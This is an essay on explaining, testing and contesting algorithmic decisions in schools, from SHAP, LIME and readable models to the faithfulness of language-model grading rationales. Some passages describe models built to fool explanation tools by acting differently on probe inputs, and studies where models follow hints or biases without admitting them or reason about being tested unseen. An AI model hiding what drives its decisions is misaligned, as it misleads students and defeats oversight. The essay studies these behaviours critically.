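A university could generate many correct explanations for a rejection and send the applicant one that mentions a mathematics grade rather than one that mentions a postcode. The applicant could not object that it was false. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output, so there is no standard for judging between competing explanations.

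A developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations hide how it makes decisions. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered records, many of which describe people who could not exist, such as a twelve-year-old with a full set of university grades. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes models built to detect such records. These models discriminated against real people but applied a harmless rule to the artificial records, on which the explanations largely depend. In tests on three datasets about crime and credit, the models decided real cases purely by race or gender. The paper reports that LIME and SHAP did not identify race or gender as important in any of the test cases.

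*SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to defeat this kind of manipulation. It may be simpler to ignore the explanations and compare the decisions across groups. The manipulated models still discriminated against real people, and anyone with enough of the models' decisions and the race or gender of the people affected would have noticed.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner can check whether an explanation matches the model only if she can run the model on records of her choice. With that access, she can test the decisions directly, for example by changing applicants' postcodes and counting how many results change, so she no longer needs the explanations. With the code and the training data she could also detect manipulation, but she still could not tell which of several honestly produced explanations was correct.

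"Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts" concludes that such explanations are either trivial or harmful in those contexts. This goes a little too far, because an explanation also commits an institution to a statement that people can compare with other evidence. In the Austrian credit case, CK had reason to doubt an explanation that showed very good credit standing, because a mobile phone operator had refused her a contract on credit grounds. But she needed a court and an expert to take the matter further, so her case also supports the paper's argument that testing matters more than explaining.

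*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support a real challenge, because someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP result is disputing only an approximation of the model. This is true of LIME, which fits a separate formula, but less true of SHAP, whose exact shares follow from the model's own outputs. It does not apply to counterfactuals, because anyone who can run the model can confirm them.

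### What it takes to overturn a decision

Even an honest explanation may not help a student who thinks the school's decision is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse, which means accepting the decision and looking for ways to change the next one. They call a decision normatively incorrect if it gets the facts wrong, as when a school punishes a student who did not cheat. They call it epistemically incorrect if it misjudges what the student's data support, as when a school gives a student an 80% risk of dropping out although only 30% of students with her record do. A decision can be epistemically correct and still get the facts wrong. For example, if a school correctly gives a group of students an 80% risk, one in five of them will not drop out.

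People usually challenge a decision by comparing its explanation with common sense. Suppose a counterfactual shows that Lena would have avoided the flag with one fewer day of absence. She objects that two such similar students should get the same decision. Even if she is right, this shows only that the model is wrong about one of them, and perhaps the school should have flagged both. Or suppose LIME gives absence a negative coefficient, as if missing school lowered the risk. The model's estimates may then be wrong for some students like Lena, but its estimate for her could still be accurate.

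Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts show, at most, that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's record. They prove the same for anchors, which are explanations that give a rule that nearly always leads to the same decision for similar people. Most models make errors somewhere, so this evidence gives a school little reason to reverse a particular decision.

One proposal is that people should be able to get other kinds of evidence, starting with what equally good models would have decided. A developer can train many models on the same data by the same procedure, varying choices such as the random starting values. If 60 out of 100 such models flag Lena and 40 do not, at least 40 of them misjudge her data, whichever answer is correct. Unless the school has a good reason to prefer its own model, it must accept at least a 40% chance that its model misjudges her data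 too. The proposal does not settle how high that chance must be before the school should reverse its decision, and training the extra models costs money.

An error in the data gives Lena firmer grounds for a challenge. If she can show that she missed one day instead of ten, and that the model would not have flagged her with the right number, the school can defend the flag only by questioning its own model. To show this, she needs to see her data and try corrected values in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues call this what-if access. It resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that the student chooses the change.

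A student may also have evidence that the model did not use. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces drafts, handwritten notes or version history. A detector's score may be reasonable for the text alone and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of factual mistakes, as long as the decision-maker has the right probabilities both with and without it. In practice, a detector cannot weigh a folder of drafts, so a person must, and the student has to persuade that person. Orion Newby had two contrary detector results and could not persuade Adelphi.

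Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR as arguably giving people a right to all this evidence already, but that right would help only when a machine decided alone. Their account also assumes that an institution wants to decide correctly by its own standards and will respond to good evidence. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when an institution does not meet those assumptions, the situation Bordt and colleagues have in mind.

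### Which problems can be fixed?

Several of these critics, including Bordt and colleagues and Günther and colleagues, accept that developers can use post-hoc explanations to find faults. A developer who sees the word "Posting" near the top of a LIME explanation, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, can remove the word, retrain the model and see what changes. She can try several methods and has no reason to choose the most flattering result. She loses an afternoon if the explanation is misleading, but a student who retakes a course because of a misleading explanation may lose a term.

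Many of the problems are practical. SHAP shares estimated from a random sample vary less when the sample is larger. A school or regulator could fix the method, its settings and the reference group before any student applies, so that nobody could choose them to suit a case. It would also have to fix how the developer encodes each feature, such as whether absence is a number of days or a yes/no answer. This choice also affects the shares, as the title of *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) indicates. Outside tests of the decisions can uncover the kind of discrimination that Slack and colleagues hid.

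Providers could also state how widely an explanation applies. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, SHAP values become informative if they come with a guarantee that they stay stable across similar records. But Lena could not have used such a guarantee to decide whether to retake the course. Even stable values can mislead if the model is not additive.

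Other problems would remain even with unlimited computing power and complete honesty. Lena's absences and her failed course raise her risk more together than separately, and nothing in the model determines how much of the extra risk belongs to each. Shapley's rule divides it in a reasonable way, but both the rule and the choice of reference student are conventions. An explanation is also limited to the features in the table, so if Lena misses school because she has a night job, and the school does not record jobs, no explanation of the model can mention it. Even when the model is simple, an explanation of it cannot establish that the model is right about her.

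A better algorithm would not overcome the limit in the theorem about unrestricted models either, because no algorithm can extract information that the explanation does not contain. But a school can avoid the problem by choosing a model of limited complexity and telling students what the limit is.

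## Can a school use a model simple enough to read?

If a model is short enough, a school can give students the whole model instead of explaining each score separately. Three readable forms suit school records, and machine learning can fit each of them to data on past students.

### Points, rules and curves

A points-based score adds up whole numbers. For Lena's school it could give one point for frequent absence and one for a failed course, with this invented table:

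| Points | Risk of dropping out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 65% |

A change of school adds no points. At the 50% threshold, this score flags the same students as the original table of eight risks, although it gives Lena a risk of 65% instead of 80%.

Doctors have written hundreds of such scores by hand. Rudin describes a program, RiskSLIM, that finds the points from data. It searches the whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the set that minimises

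average error + λ × (number of features that get points)

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to have one feature fewer. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is easier, but according to Rudin it tends to give less accurate scores.

A short decision tree or a rule list uses conditions instead of sums. A rule list for the same school could be:

1. If the student is not often absent, do not flag.
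2. Otherwise, if the student has failed a course, flag.
3. Otherwise, do not flag.

This list also gives the same flags as the original model. CORELS, a program that learns rule lists, minimises the list's error rate on past cases plus a penalty of λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the list includes a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older methods add one condition at a time without looking for the best list overall, and Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions when five would be just as accurate.

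A generalised additive model has one curve for each feature and adds up the values from the curves. The two-feature formula from the first section used a straight line for absence, so every day added 0.15 to z. Suppose a curve instead adds nothing for the first five days, 1.5 at ten days and 2.2 from fifteen days onwards. A student with ten absences and two failed courses still has a risk of 0.52. With twenty absences, the student's risk is 0.69 using the curve and 0.83 using the straight line. The school can print each curve as a graph, and a parent can look up how much her child's absences added to z.

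Explainable boosting machines, which Microsoft Research developed, are a modern version of this form. They build each curve from many small decision trees. They can also add terms for pairs of features, and the school can print each of these terms as a coloured grid. Lena's school would need one for absences and failed courses, because the two interact. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), these models are about as accurate as leading black boxes.

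### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should look for a readable model before they try to explain a black box. She first considers explanations that are themselves simpler models, built to imitate the black box. If the imitation agreed with the black box in every case, the school could use the imitation instead. An imitation that is still needed as an explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box for 90% of students, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a student cannot tell which group she is in.

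Schools can already get such imitations. *Unpacking the Black Box* describes a system that predicts whether students will graduate or drop out. The system uses a decision tree to imitate the whole model and LIME to explain individual predictions.

An imitation can also reproduce the results while using features the original model doesn't use. Suppose a dropout model uses only grades and absences, and poorer students tend to have lower grades. An imitation based on family income might predict most of the flags correctly, but a student who relied on it for an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model had flagged her for being poor.

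Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too broad. It applies to LIME and imitation models, but not to counterfactuals or exact SHAP shares. A better criticism of those two is her separate point that explanations often leave out too much to be useful.

The second part of the argument is that a readable model is often as accurate, or nearly as accurate, as a more complex one. The models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best one form what Rudin calls the Rashomon set. Past records are limited, so there is usually no single model that clearly fits them best, and quite different formulas may fit about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a reason to expect readable models in many fields, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a particular school, and finding one may take a lot of computing.

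Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but on data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. The work she cites is in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, so it does not show whether the same is true in schools.

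### How much accuracy do readable models lose on student data?

In *Bringing Transparency to Predictive Analytics*, Bird, Castleman and colleagues compared six kinds of model on records from Virginia's community colleges. The figures here come from their own summary, *Big Data on Campus*, in Education Next. The models predicted which of 331,254 students who enrolled between 2007 and 2012 would complete a qualification within six years. XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, was the most accurate. At a college with 33,000 students, it would make 681 more correct predictions than linear regression, a gain of 2.1 percentage points. A neural network would make only 287 more than linear regression.

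In *Interpretable Models Do Not Compromise Accuracy or Fairness in Predicting College Success*, Kung and Yu found no gain from a random forest. They used records of 1,971 students in ten online science and mathematics courses at a US public university. One set of models predicted whether a student would score above the class median in the course, and another predicted whether the student's grades the following year would be above the median.

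| Data and prediction | Linear or logistic regression | Single decision tree | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, qualification within six years | 82% | Not tested | 84% (XGBoost) |
| Online courses, course score | 70.1% | 66.7% | 69.6% (random forest) |
| Online courses, next year's grades | 72.4% | 71.4% | 72.3% (random forest) |

The figures are shares of correct predictions. The differences between logistic regression and the random forest are too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. The single tree did worse on the course score, so a school that wants rules instead of weights may have to give up more accuracy.

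A simple model predicted best in one recent study, and a more complex one did in another. *Explainable AI and Machine Learning for Exam-based Student Evaluation* (2025) reports that ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, was the best at predicting students' grade averages. It explains this model with SHAP and LIME, although the weights can be read directly. *A Modular and Explainable Machine Learning Pipeline for Student Dropout Prediction* (2025) tested nine methods on 17,883 students at a Moroccan institution, and XGBoost performed best. If one student who dropped out and one who did not are picked at random, XGBoost gives the first a higher risk 99.3% of the time. It also performed best on a public dataset of 4,424 Portuguese students, with 92.2% on the same measure.

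The Moroccan figure is so high that the model may have used information that arrives too late for a warning. The model's features record whether an administrative hold, such as a block on registration, ever applied to the student, and some holds may have been placed when the student was already leaving. The significance tests compared XGBoost only with two other combinations of trees, not with logistic regression, and it was clearly better than just one of them.

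*Predictive Models for Educational Purposes*, a review of 124 studies, contradicts Rudin more directly. It finds that machine learning consistently outperforms traditional models in education. However, the studies processed their data in different ways, which the review lists as a weakness. Another problem with such literature, according to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, is that researchers often compare models to present a new one, which can bias the comparison in the new model's favour.

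The same work tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets from many fields. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, such as a grade. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as dropout, no method was reliably ahead, and the characteristics of a dataset did not help predict which would do best, so a school's developer has to try several. These tests compared readable methods only with one another. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared them with black boxes, and the work cites it as strong evidence that additive models need not be less accurate, though it used a narrower selection of datasets.

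The Virginia results suggest that a readable formula can nearly match a black box if people prepare its data carefully by hand. The researchers measured how often a model ranks a student who graduated above one who did not. Linear regression scored 0.76 at first, 0.81 when they chose past records that better resembled those of current students, and 0.88 when they also added more detailed features, such as results for each term. Switching to XGBoost then added only 0.02. With basic features, however, strong results required a more complex model, which can do some of that preparation on its own.

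The models were similarly accurate but did not always flag the same students. XGBoost put only 60% of the students whom the linear regression rated as high risk in its own high-risk group. This supports Rudin's claim that many different models fit about equally well, but it also means that whether a readable model flags a particular student may depend on the developer's choice of method.

### When a simple form is still hard to read

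Lipton warned that even a linear regression becomes hard to follow when it has too many features, and the Virginia data offered hundreds. An additive model with forty curves has the same problem, and terms for pairs of features make it worse. A developer can remove the terms that make a model hard to follow, but *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses explainable boosting machines to control turbines, acknowledges that this may reduce accuracy.

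Weights also become harder to interpret when they vary between groups. In the two-feature formula, each day of absence multiplies the odds of dropping out (the risk divided by one minus the risk) by e^0.15, or about 1.16. *Modelling higher education dropouts using sparse and interpretable post-clustering logistic regression* (Nigri, Bilancia and colleagues, 2025) uses software to sort Italian university students into groups, then lets the weights differ by group. If the weight for absence were 0.15 in one group and 0.25 in another, each day would multiply the odds by about 1.16 in the first group and 1.28 in the second. To explain the effect of a day's absence, the school would have to say which group the student was in and how the software had put her there. Nigri and colleagues keep the model manageable with a penalty that removes the less useful features.

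Readable features do not make a model readable. In *The CAPIRE Curriculum Graph*, Paz (2025) used random forests to predict dropout among 1,343 civil engineering students in Argentina. Paz added features that any lecturer would understand, such as how many credits a student cannot take because of missing prerequisites. These features raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for students who drop out and for those who stay, by 0.87 percentage points. Paz calls the forests interpretable, but a person would have to follow every tree to see how they produce a score.

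### Bad proxies and secret formulas

A clear model can still use the wrong information. Rudin mentions a points score from 1928 for predicting whether prisoners would break parole, which counted being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" against a man. Gothenburg's straight-line distances and England's use of schools' past results were simple rules too. Anyone who reads such rules can object to them, which is an advantage over a black box, but someone has to notice the problem. In some experiments, people who could see a clear model still failed to notice its mistakes.

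Some features act as proxies for personal characteristics such as race without the formula showing it. In Virginia, removing race and other personal characteristics left the models' accuracy almost unchanged, because features such as grades carried much of the same information. Black students had an average grade of 2.13, against 2.63 for other students, so a formula that lists only grades and credits would still rate more Black students as high risk. Similarly, Kung and Yu's logistic regression placed fewer students with weak school grades in the top half of the class than actually reached it, which exaggerated an existing gap.

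A vendor can also keep a simple formula secret. According to Rudin, the published documentation of COMPAS suggests that people could read the model if its owner released it. She sees a commercial reason for secrecy, since a company cannot easily charge for predictions that customers can calculate themselves. Education Next reports that private companies own most machine-learning models in higher education and reveal little about them. It cites an estimate that each institution buying such a service pays $300,000 a year.

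### Essays, speech and images

The readable forms need features that already mean something to people, such as days absent or courses failed. An essay reaches the computer as a string of tokens, a recording as sound levels and a photograph as pixels, and a student can't learn anything useful from the weight on a single pixel. A developer could build a points score from an essay's word count and spelling mistakes, but students could then raise their grades by writing longer essays without improving their arguments.

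Leonelli argues that Rudin's choice between a readable model and a black box no longer exists in many places where institutions use language models: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes letting a language model extract facts from a text and pass them to a separate, readable model that draws the conclusion. In a school, the language model might judge whether an essay has a thesis, uses evidence and answers an objection, and a published points system could turn those three judgements into a grade. Students could check the addition, but the judgement that an essay "uses evidence" would still come from a black box. Leonelli acknowledges that reliably translating text into such facts is an unsolved problem.

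For images, Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples. Such a network might identify a sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training examples. These networks use the comparisons to reach their answers, and they were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But their measure of resemblance is learned, so a person can see which parts the network matched without being able to work out why they counted as similar.

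### What a school gives up

Schools can use readable models for decisions based on records they already keep in tables, such as dropout warnings, course placement by grades and test results, and the part of an admissions score that comes from grades. Allocating school places by distance needs only published rules, not a learned model. No complete readable substitute is available for models that grade essays or spoken exams, watch students on camera, or detect AI-written text.

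The simpler models were about two percentage points less accurate in Virginia and no less accurate in Kung and Yu's study. Whether two points matter depends on the decision. A college that uses the score only to offer tutoring might reasonably prefer the more complex model for its 681 additional correct predictions, since a wrong flag leads to little more than a conversation. If a school uses the score to keep students out of an advanced course, two points are a weak reason to deny them a formula they could check.

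Readable models also take more work. Staff have to choose meaningful features, and programs that search for very short models take much longer to run. Many schools have nobody who can do this work. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. A school could write that requirement into its contract and have the vendor run the comparison on the records of the school's own past students.

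## Can a language model explain the grade it gave?

Schools have no readable model that can fully replace a language model that grades essays, but they can ask the language model to explain a grade. It will write a fluent paragraph using the terms of the marking criteria, which looks like the explanation a student wants. Whether this rationale describes what produced the grade depends partly on whether the model wrote the rationale or the grade first.

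### The order of grade and reasons

Suppose the instructions ask for a mark out of 100 followed by a comment. The model processes the criteria and the essay, and the software picks 68 as the next token. The model writes the comment afterwards, so the comment cannot have caused the mark. It is also based on a text that now includes the 68. If a technician changed the 68 to 48 before the model wrote the comment, the model would probably give reasons for a 48. The comment may still be accurate, since the same weakness in the essay could have lowered the mark and then been mentioned in the comment, but nothing in the process ensures this.

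If the model writes the comment before the mark, the comment can influence the mark. The same is true of a chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps that many current models write before they answer. But the essay is still part of the input when the model produces the mark, so its length or vocabulary can affect the mark without being mentioned in the reasoning.

The model may also be close to a decision before it writes anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal values, to study questions that came with a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would use the hint as well as a language model did after reading the whole chain of thought. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) applies probes to 25 models that score essays.

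A school may not be able to see the chain of thought. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, notes that the OpenAI and Google models it tested, and the newest Anthropic models, show only a summary of it.

### A comment about structure and a mark for length

Suppose a model gives a 600-word essay a mark of 68 and comments that the essay is well structured because each paragraph opens with a clear point. Suppose also that the mark depends almost entirely on length, rising by about six points per hundred words. A researcher could discover this by having the model grade altered versions of the essay.

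| Version of the essay | Words | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 68 |
| Opening sentence of each paragraph deleted | 540 | 64 |
| Other sentences of the same total length deleted | 540 | 64 |
| All sentences in random order | 600 | 68 |
| Repetitive filler added | 750 | 77 |

Deleting the opening sentences lowers the mark by four points, but so does deleting any other 60 words, so this test can't confirm the comment. Changing structure and length separately shows that the comment misstates the reason for the mark. Shuffling the sentences destroys the structure but leaves the mark at 68, while adding filler raises it by nine points without improving the essay. Results from a real grader would rarely be this clear, and its marks may vary between runs, so the researcher would need to test many essays and run each one several times.

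If the model wrote its comment before the mark, the researcher could also change "well structured" to "badly structured" in the comment, leave the essay alone, and have the model produce the mark again. If the mark is still 68, the remark about structure had no effect. If it drops to 60, the remark is part of the cause. Even then, the model may have praised the structure because the essay was long. Length would then have raised the mark through the comment, and a student who improved her structure would not get a higher mark. The researcher can rule this out only by changing the essay itself.

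Length affects how language models evaluate texts. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare summaries of documents. Cues of verbosity and confidence shifted the models' verdicts and explanations, even when the summaries were identical.

### Deleting the sentences a model cites

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) applies a deletion test to the task of scoring the feedback teachers give in class. The study used transcripts of more than 1,600 elementary mathematics lessons, cut into 6,005 segments of about 15 minutes. An expert had rated the feedback in each segment from 1 to 7. The researchers trained eight smaller language models on 4,775 segments. They then had these models score the other 1,230, along with nine general-purpose models that were given only instructions and examples.

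For the trained models, the researchers used SHAP to calculate each sentence's share of the score. They asked the general-purpose models to list the ten sentences that had most influenced the score. They then deleted each model's top ten sentences one at a time and had that model rescore the segment after each deletion.

Deleting the sentence that SHAP ranked first lowered the average score by up to 0.08 points. The score changed little when the deleted sentence was the one a general-purpose model had ranked first, and for five of the nine models the average rose slightly. In a typical segment, the two methods' lists of ten sentences had only one or two in common.

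In a further test, the researchers swapped the lists between the two kinds of model. Deleting the sentences listed by the general-purpose models changed the trained models' scores much less than deleting the SHAP sentences did. Deleting just the top SHAP sentence often changed a general-purpose model's score. Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful, and that current rationales from language models are unreliable as faithful justifications for such scores.

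The total effects do not support such a large difference. In the published figures, the average fall after ten deletions is 0.18 points for the eight trained models with SHAP and 0.17 for the nine general-purpose models with their own lists. The largest fall, 0.39, came from a general-purpose model, Qwen3 235B. For six models, the researchers also deleted random sentences of similar length. Deleting the chosen sentences had a larger effect in all six, although the difference was tiny for one general-purpose model. These averages may hide larger effects in individual segments because rises and falls cancel out.

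The test also favours SHAP, because SHAP works out a sentence's share of the score from how the score changes when sentences are missing, which is nearly what a deletion test measures. The general-purpose models were instead given a finished score and asked which sentences had influenced it. Their instructions described the score as an expert's rating, although it had come from a model. The lists therefore show which sentences a model picks to account for a given score. They are not evidence about reasons that a model writes before it decides.

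None of the models scored the segments accurately. The best of the trained models was off by 0.96 points on average, no better than giving every segment the median score, and the best general-purpose model was off by 1.02.

### Rationales that sound like a teacher's

Another way to judge a rationale is to compare it with one that a human marker wrote for the same essay. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, did this with 30 emails that US college students wrote in Chinese. An experienced marker and seven language models each graded the emails from 0 to 6 and gave reasons. Software turned each rationale into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. A result of 1 means two lists match exactly, and 0 means no similarity.

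For six of the seven models, average similarity to the human rationales was higher when the model's grade differed from the marker's by one point than when the grades matched. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 0.62 with a one-point difference and 0.57 with matching grades. Across the models, the average for matching grades ranged from 0.43 to 0.60. The groups are small, in one case a single essay, so the differences may be due to chance, but they do not support Hua and colleagues' statement that matching grades went with consistently higher similarity. Hua and colleagues take that pattern as support for the idea that the better models reason much as the marker does.

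Even a much higher similarity would not show that the model and the marker had graded for the same reasons. The marker had given the models the official criteria and sample essays, some of which the marker had graded, so we would expect shared phrases. The researchers also removed common function words before the comparison, using a standard list that includes "not", so "not coherent" and "coherent" would look the same.

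A more basic problem is that a model's rationale can match a human marker's without reflecting how the model reached its grade. In the invented example, a human marker might also have written that the essay was well structured, and might have based the mark on that. The two comments would be identical, although the human's mark came from structure and the model's from length. Similar wording is evidence that a rationale is plausible, but testing whether it is faithful requires changing the essay or the reasoning and seeing what happens to the grade.

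### Influences that rationales leave out

A researcher can also add something irrelevant to the input and check whether it changes the verdict, and whether the rationale mentions it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six language models pairs of texts and asked which was better and why. They labelled one text as old, from 1950, and the other as new, from 2025, then swapped the labels. The texts themselves stayed the same. For 100 pairs of creative writing, the results were:

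| Model | Shift towards the text labelled new, in percentage points | Rationales that mention the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% |

When judging answers to factual questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in about half of their rationales, yet the date labels still shifted their verdicts by more than 30 points. Marioriyad and colleagues also found that models favoured texts labelled as the work of educated writers but hardly ever mentioned this in their rationales. A school that leaves names or course levels on essays could introduce a similar influence. However, these are older models, and they were required to give the verdict before the reason.

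Models that reason before answering can also leave out things that influenced their answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the best-known evidence, which comes from multiple-choice questions. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in a set of worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. Models then tended to pick that position on new questions. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

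*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models trained to write a long chain of thought. The researchers added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Redwood Research has since repeated the experiment on thirty models, including several from 2026, and all of them still sometimes followed wrong hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed them most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints. Models with public parameters mentioned hints the most. The exact percentages are less certain, because Redwood could not reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 figures and two language models used to judge the same transcripts gave different rates for how often the reasoning acknowledged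 a hint.

Whether a model's written reasoning reveals an influence depends partly on how much work the model must do to use it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models questions they could normally answer. Some questions came with a wrong answer stated plainly, and others with a small calculation that led to the wrong answer. All eleven models followed the plain hints more often than chance, and often did not mention them. GPT-5.5 did this most, picking the wrong answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it picked that answer when given no hint. When the hint had to be calculated, most models rarely followed it without writing out the steps. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always openly.

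This helps people who read a model's reasoning to catch complicated misbehaviour, but it helps less with grading. An essay's length, its polish or a name at the top is more like the plain hint, because a model can probably respond to it without writing out any steps.

How often a model's reasoning mentions an influence also depends on where the influence comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, showed 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and then asked for an opinion. They counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. Every model recorded this less often when the preference came from a file fetched by a software tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the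 preference from emails or notes. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. An essay grader connected to a school's files could pick up a teacher's opinions in the same way and favour essays that share them.

Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's tests found a "substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought can be monitored. Anthropic writes that its Mythos 5 model often reasons about being tested and does not always put that reasoning into words.

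### Is an incomplete rationale unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that tests with hints treat incomplete rationales as unfaithful. Any short account of a huge calculation must be incomplete, and a rationale that leaves out a hint may still describe part of what happened. They tested three small models, and by the usual standard at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful because they did not mention the hint. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced those chains of thought with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The reasoning had therefore helped to produce those answers, even though it left out the hint.

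The researchers also let the models try again. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts about 90% of the time. This suggests the model could report the hint's influence but often left it out. More attempts made little difference when the hint was a tag in the question's metadata or a pattern of black squares.

The objection is right about what these tests measure. Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought need not cover every internal step, but they require it to identify all the causally important factors. For a student, a factor worth nine marks is important. She also receives only one comment, so it doesn't help her that another attempt might have mentioned length. She will draw the same wrong conclusion about how to improve whether her comment is unfaithful or only incomplete.

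A school can reduce the problem by changing how the model grades. Tapwal and colleagues tested a procedure in which the model first writes notes on each criterion and cites passages as evidence. The software then locks the notes, and the model must base its scores on them alone. This made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels. For essays, the procedure would stop length from directly affecting the mark, provided the model no longer sees the essay when it scores. Length could still affect the mark through the notes, since a longer essay has more passages to cite.

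### What a teacher can check

A teacher can check many of a rationale's claims about an essay without knowing anything about the model. For example, if the model comments that the second paragraph gives no source for its figures, the teacher can read that paragraph. If it does give a source, the comment is wrong and the mark needs review. Otherwise, the comment is useful feedback, even if the mark was really based on the essay's length. Nobody can check a comment such as "lacks depth" this way, so a school could require the model to quote a passage for every criticism.

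The teacher can also check whether the rationale fits the mark. Barez and colleagues describe chains of thought in which a model makes an error and then continues as if it had not. In one example, the model calculates the side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct value, 13. If a grading comment lists 20, 25 and 18 points for three criteria, which add up to 63, but the total mark is 68, the written steps did not produce the mark.

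If every claim in the model's rationale is true and the criteria attach that mark to those strengths and weaknesses, the teacher can adopt the rationale as a justification. How the model produced the mark then no longer matters for this essay, because the teacher has reached the mark on grounds that anyone can examine. But a true rationale can still be selective. The model might criticise a short essay for missing sources and not mention the same fault in a long one. A teacher who checks one essay at a time would agree with both comments and never notice the inconsistency.

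## What does looking inside a model reveal?

A teacher can check whether a model's comment is true of an essay, but not whether the comment describes how the model reached the mark. Researchers who have the model's parameters can investigate this by examining its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the essay and producing the mark.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain where these numbers come from. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a series of layers. Each layer performs a calculation on the lists and adds the result to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for each possible next token, such as "68".

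One number in such a list rarely means anything by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns of change across the whole list. In an invented example with lists of only three numbers, well-organised essays give values near (3, −1, 1) and badly organised ones near (2, 0, 1). Subtracting the second list from the first gives (1, −1, 0), a direction that may represent organisation.

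### Probes

A probe tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

prediction = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the activation. Researchers fit b and the weights on texts for which they know the right answer, such as a human marker's score. If the probe then predicts the scores of new texts, the activations contain information about quality.

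*Inside the Scorer* applied this test to 25 open-weight language models with 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters. It used 75 answers from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. Human markers had given each answer an overall score. The researchers gave each model a grading prompt and recorded its activations at the point where it would write the score. They trained a probe on all the answers to a task except one, used it to predict the human score of the answer left out, and repeated this for every answer and every layer.

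They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Task | Answers | Average length | Mean R² at the best layer | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21 | 47 words | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| Emails | 24 | 117 words | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| Essays | 30 | 214 words | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

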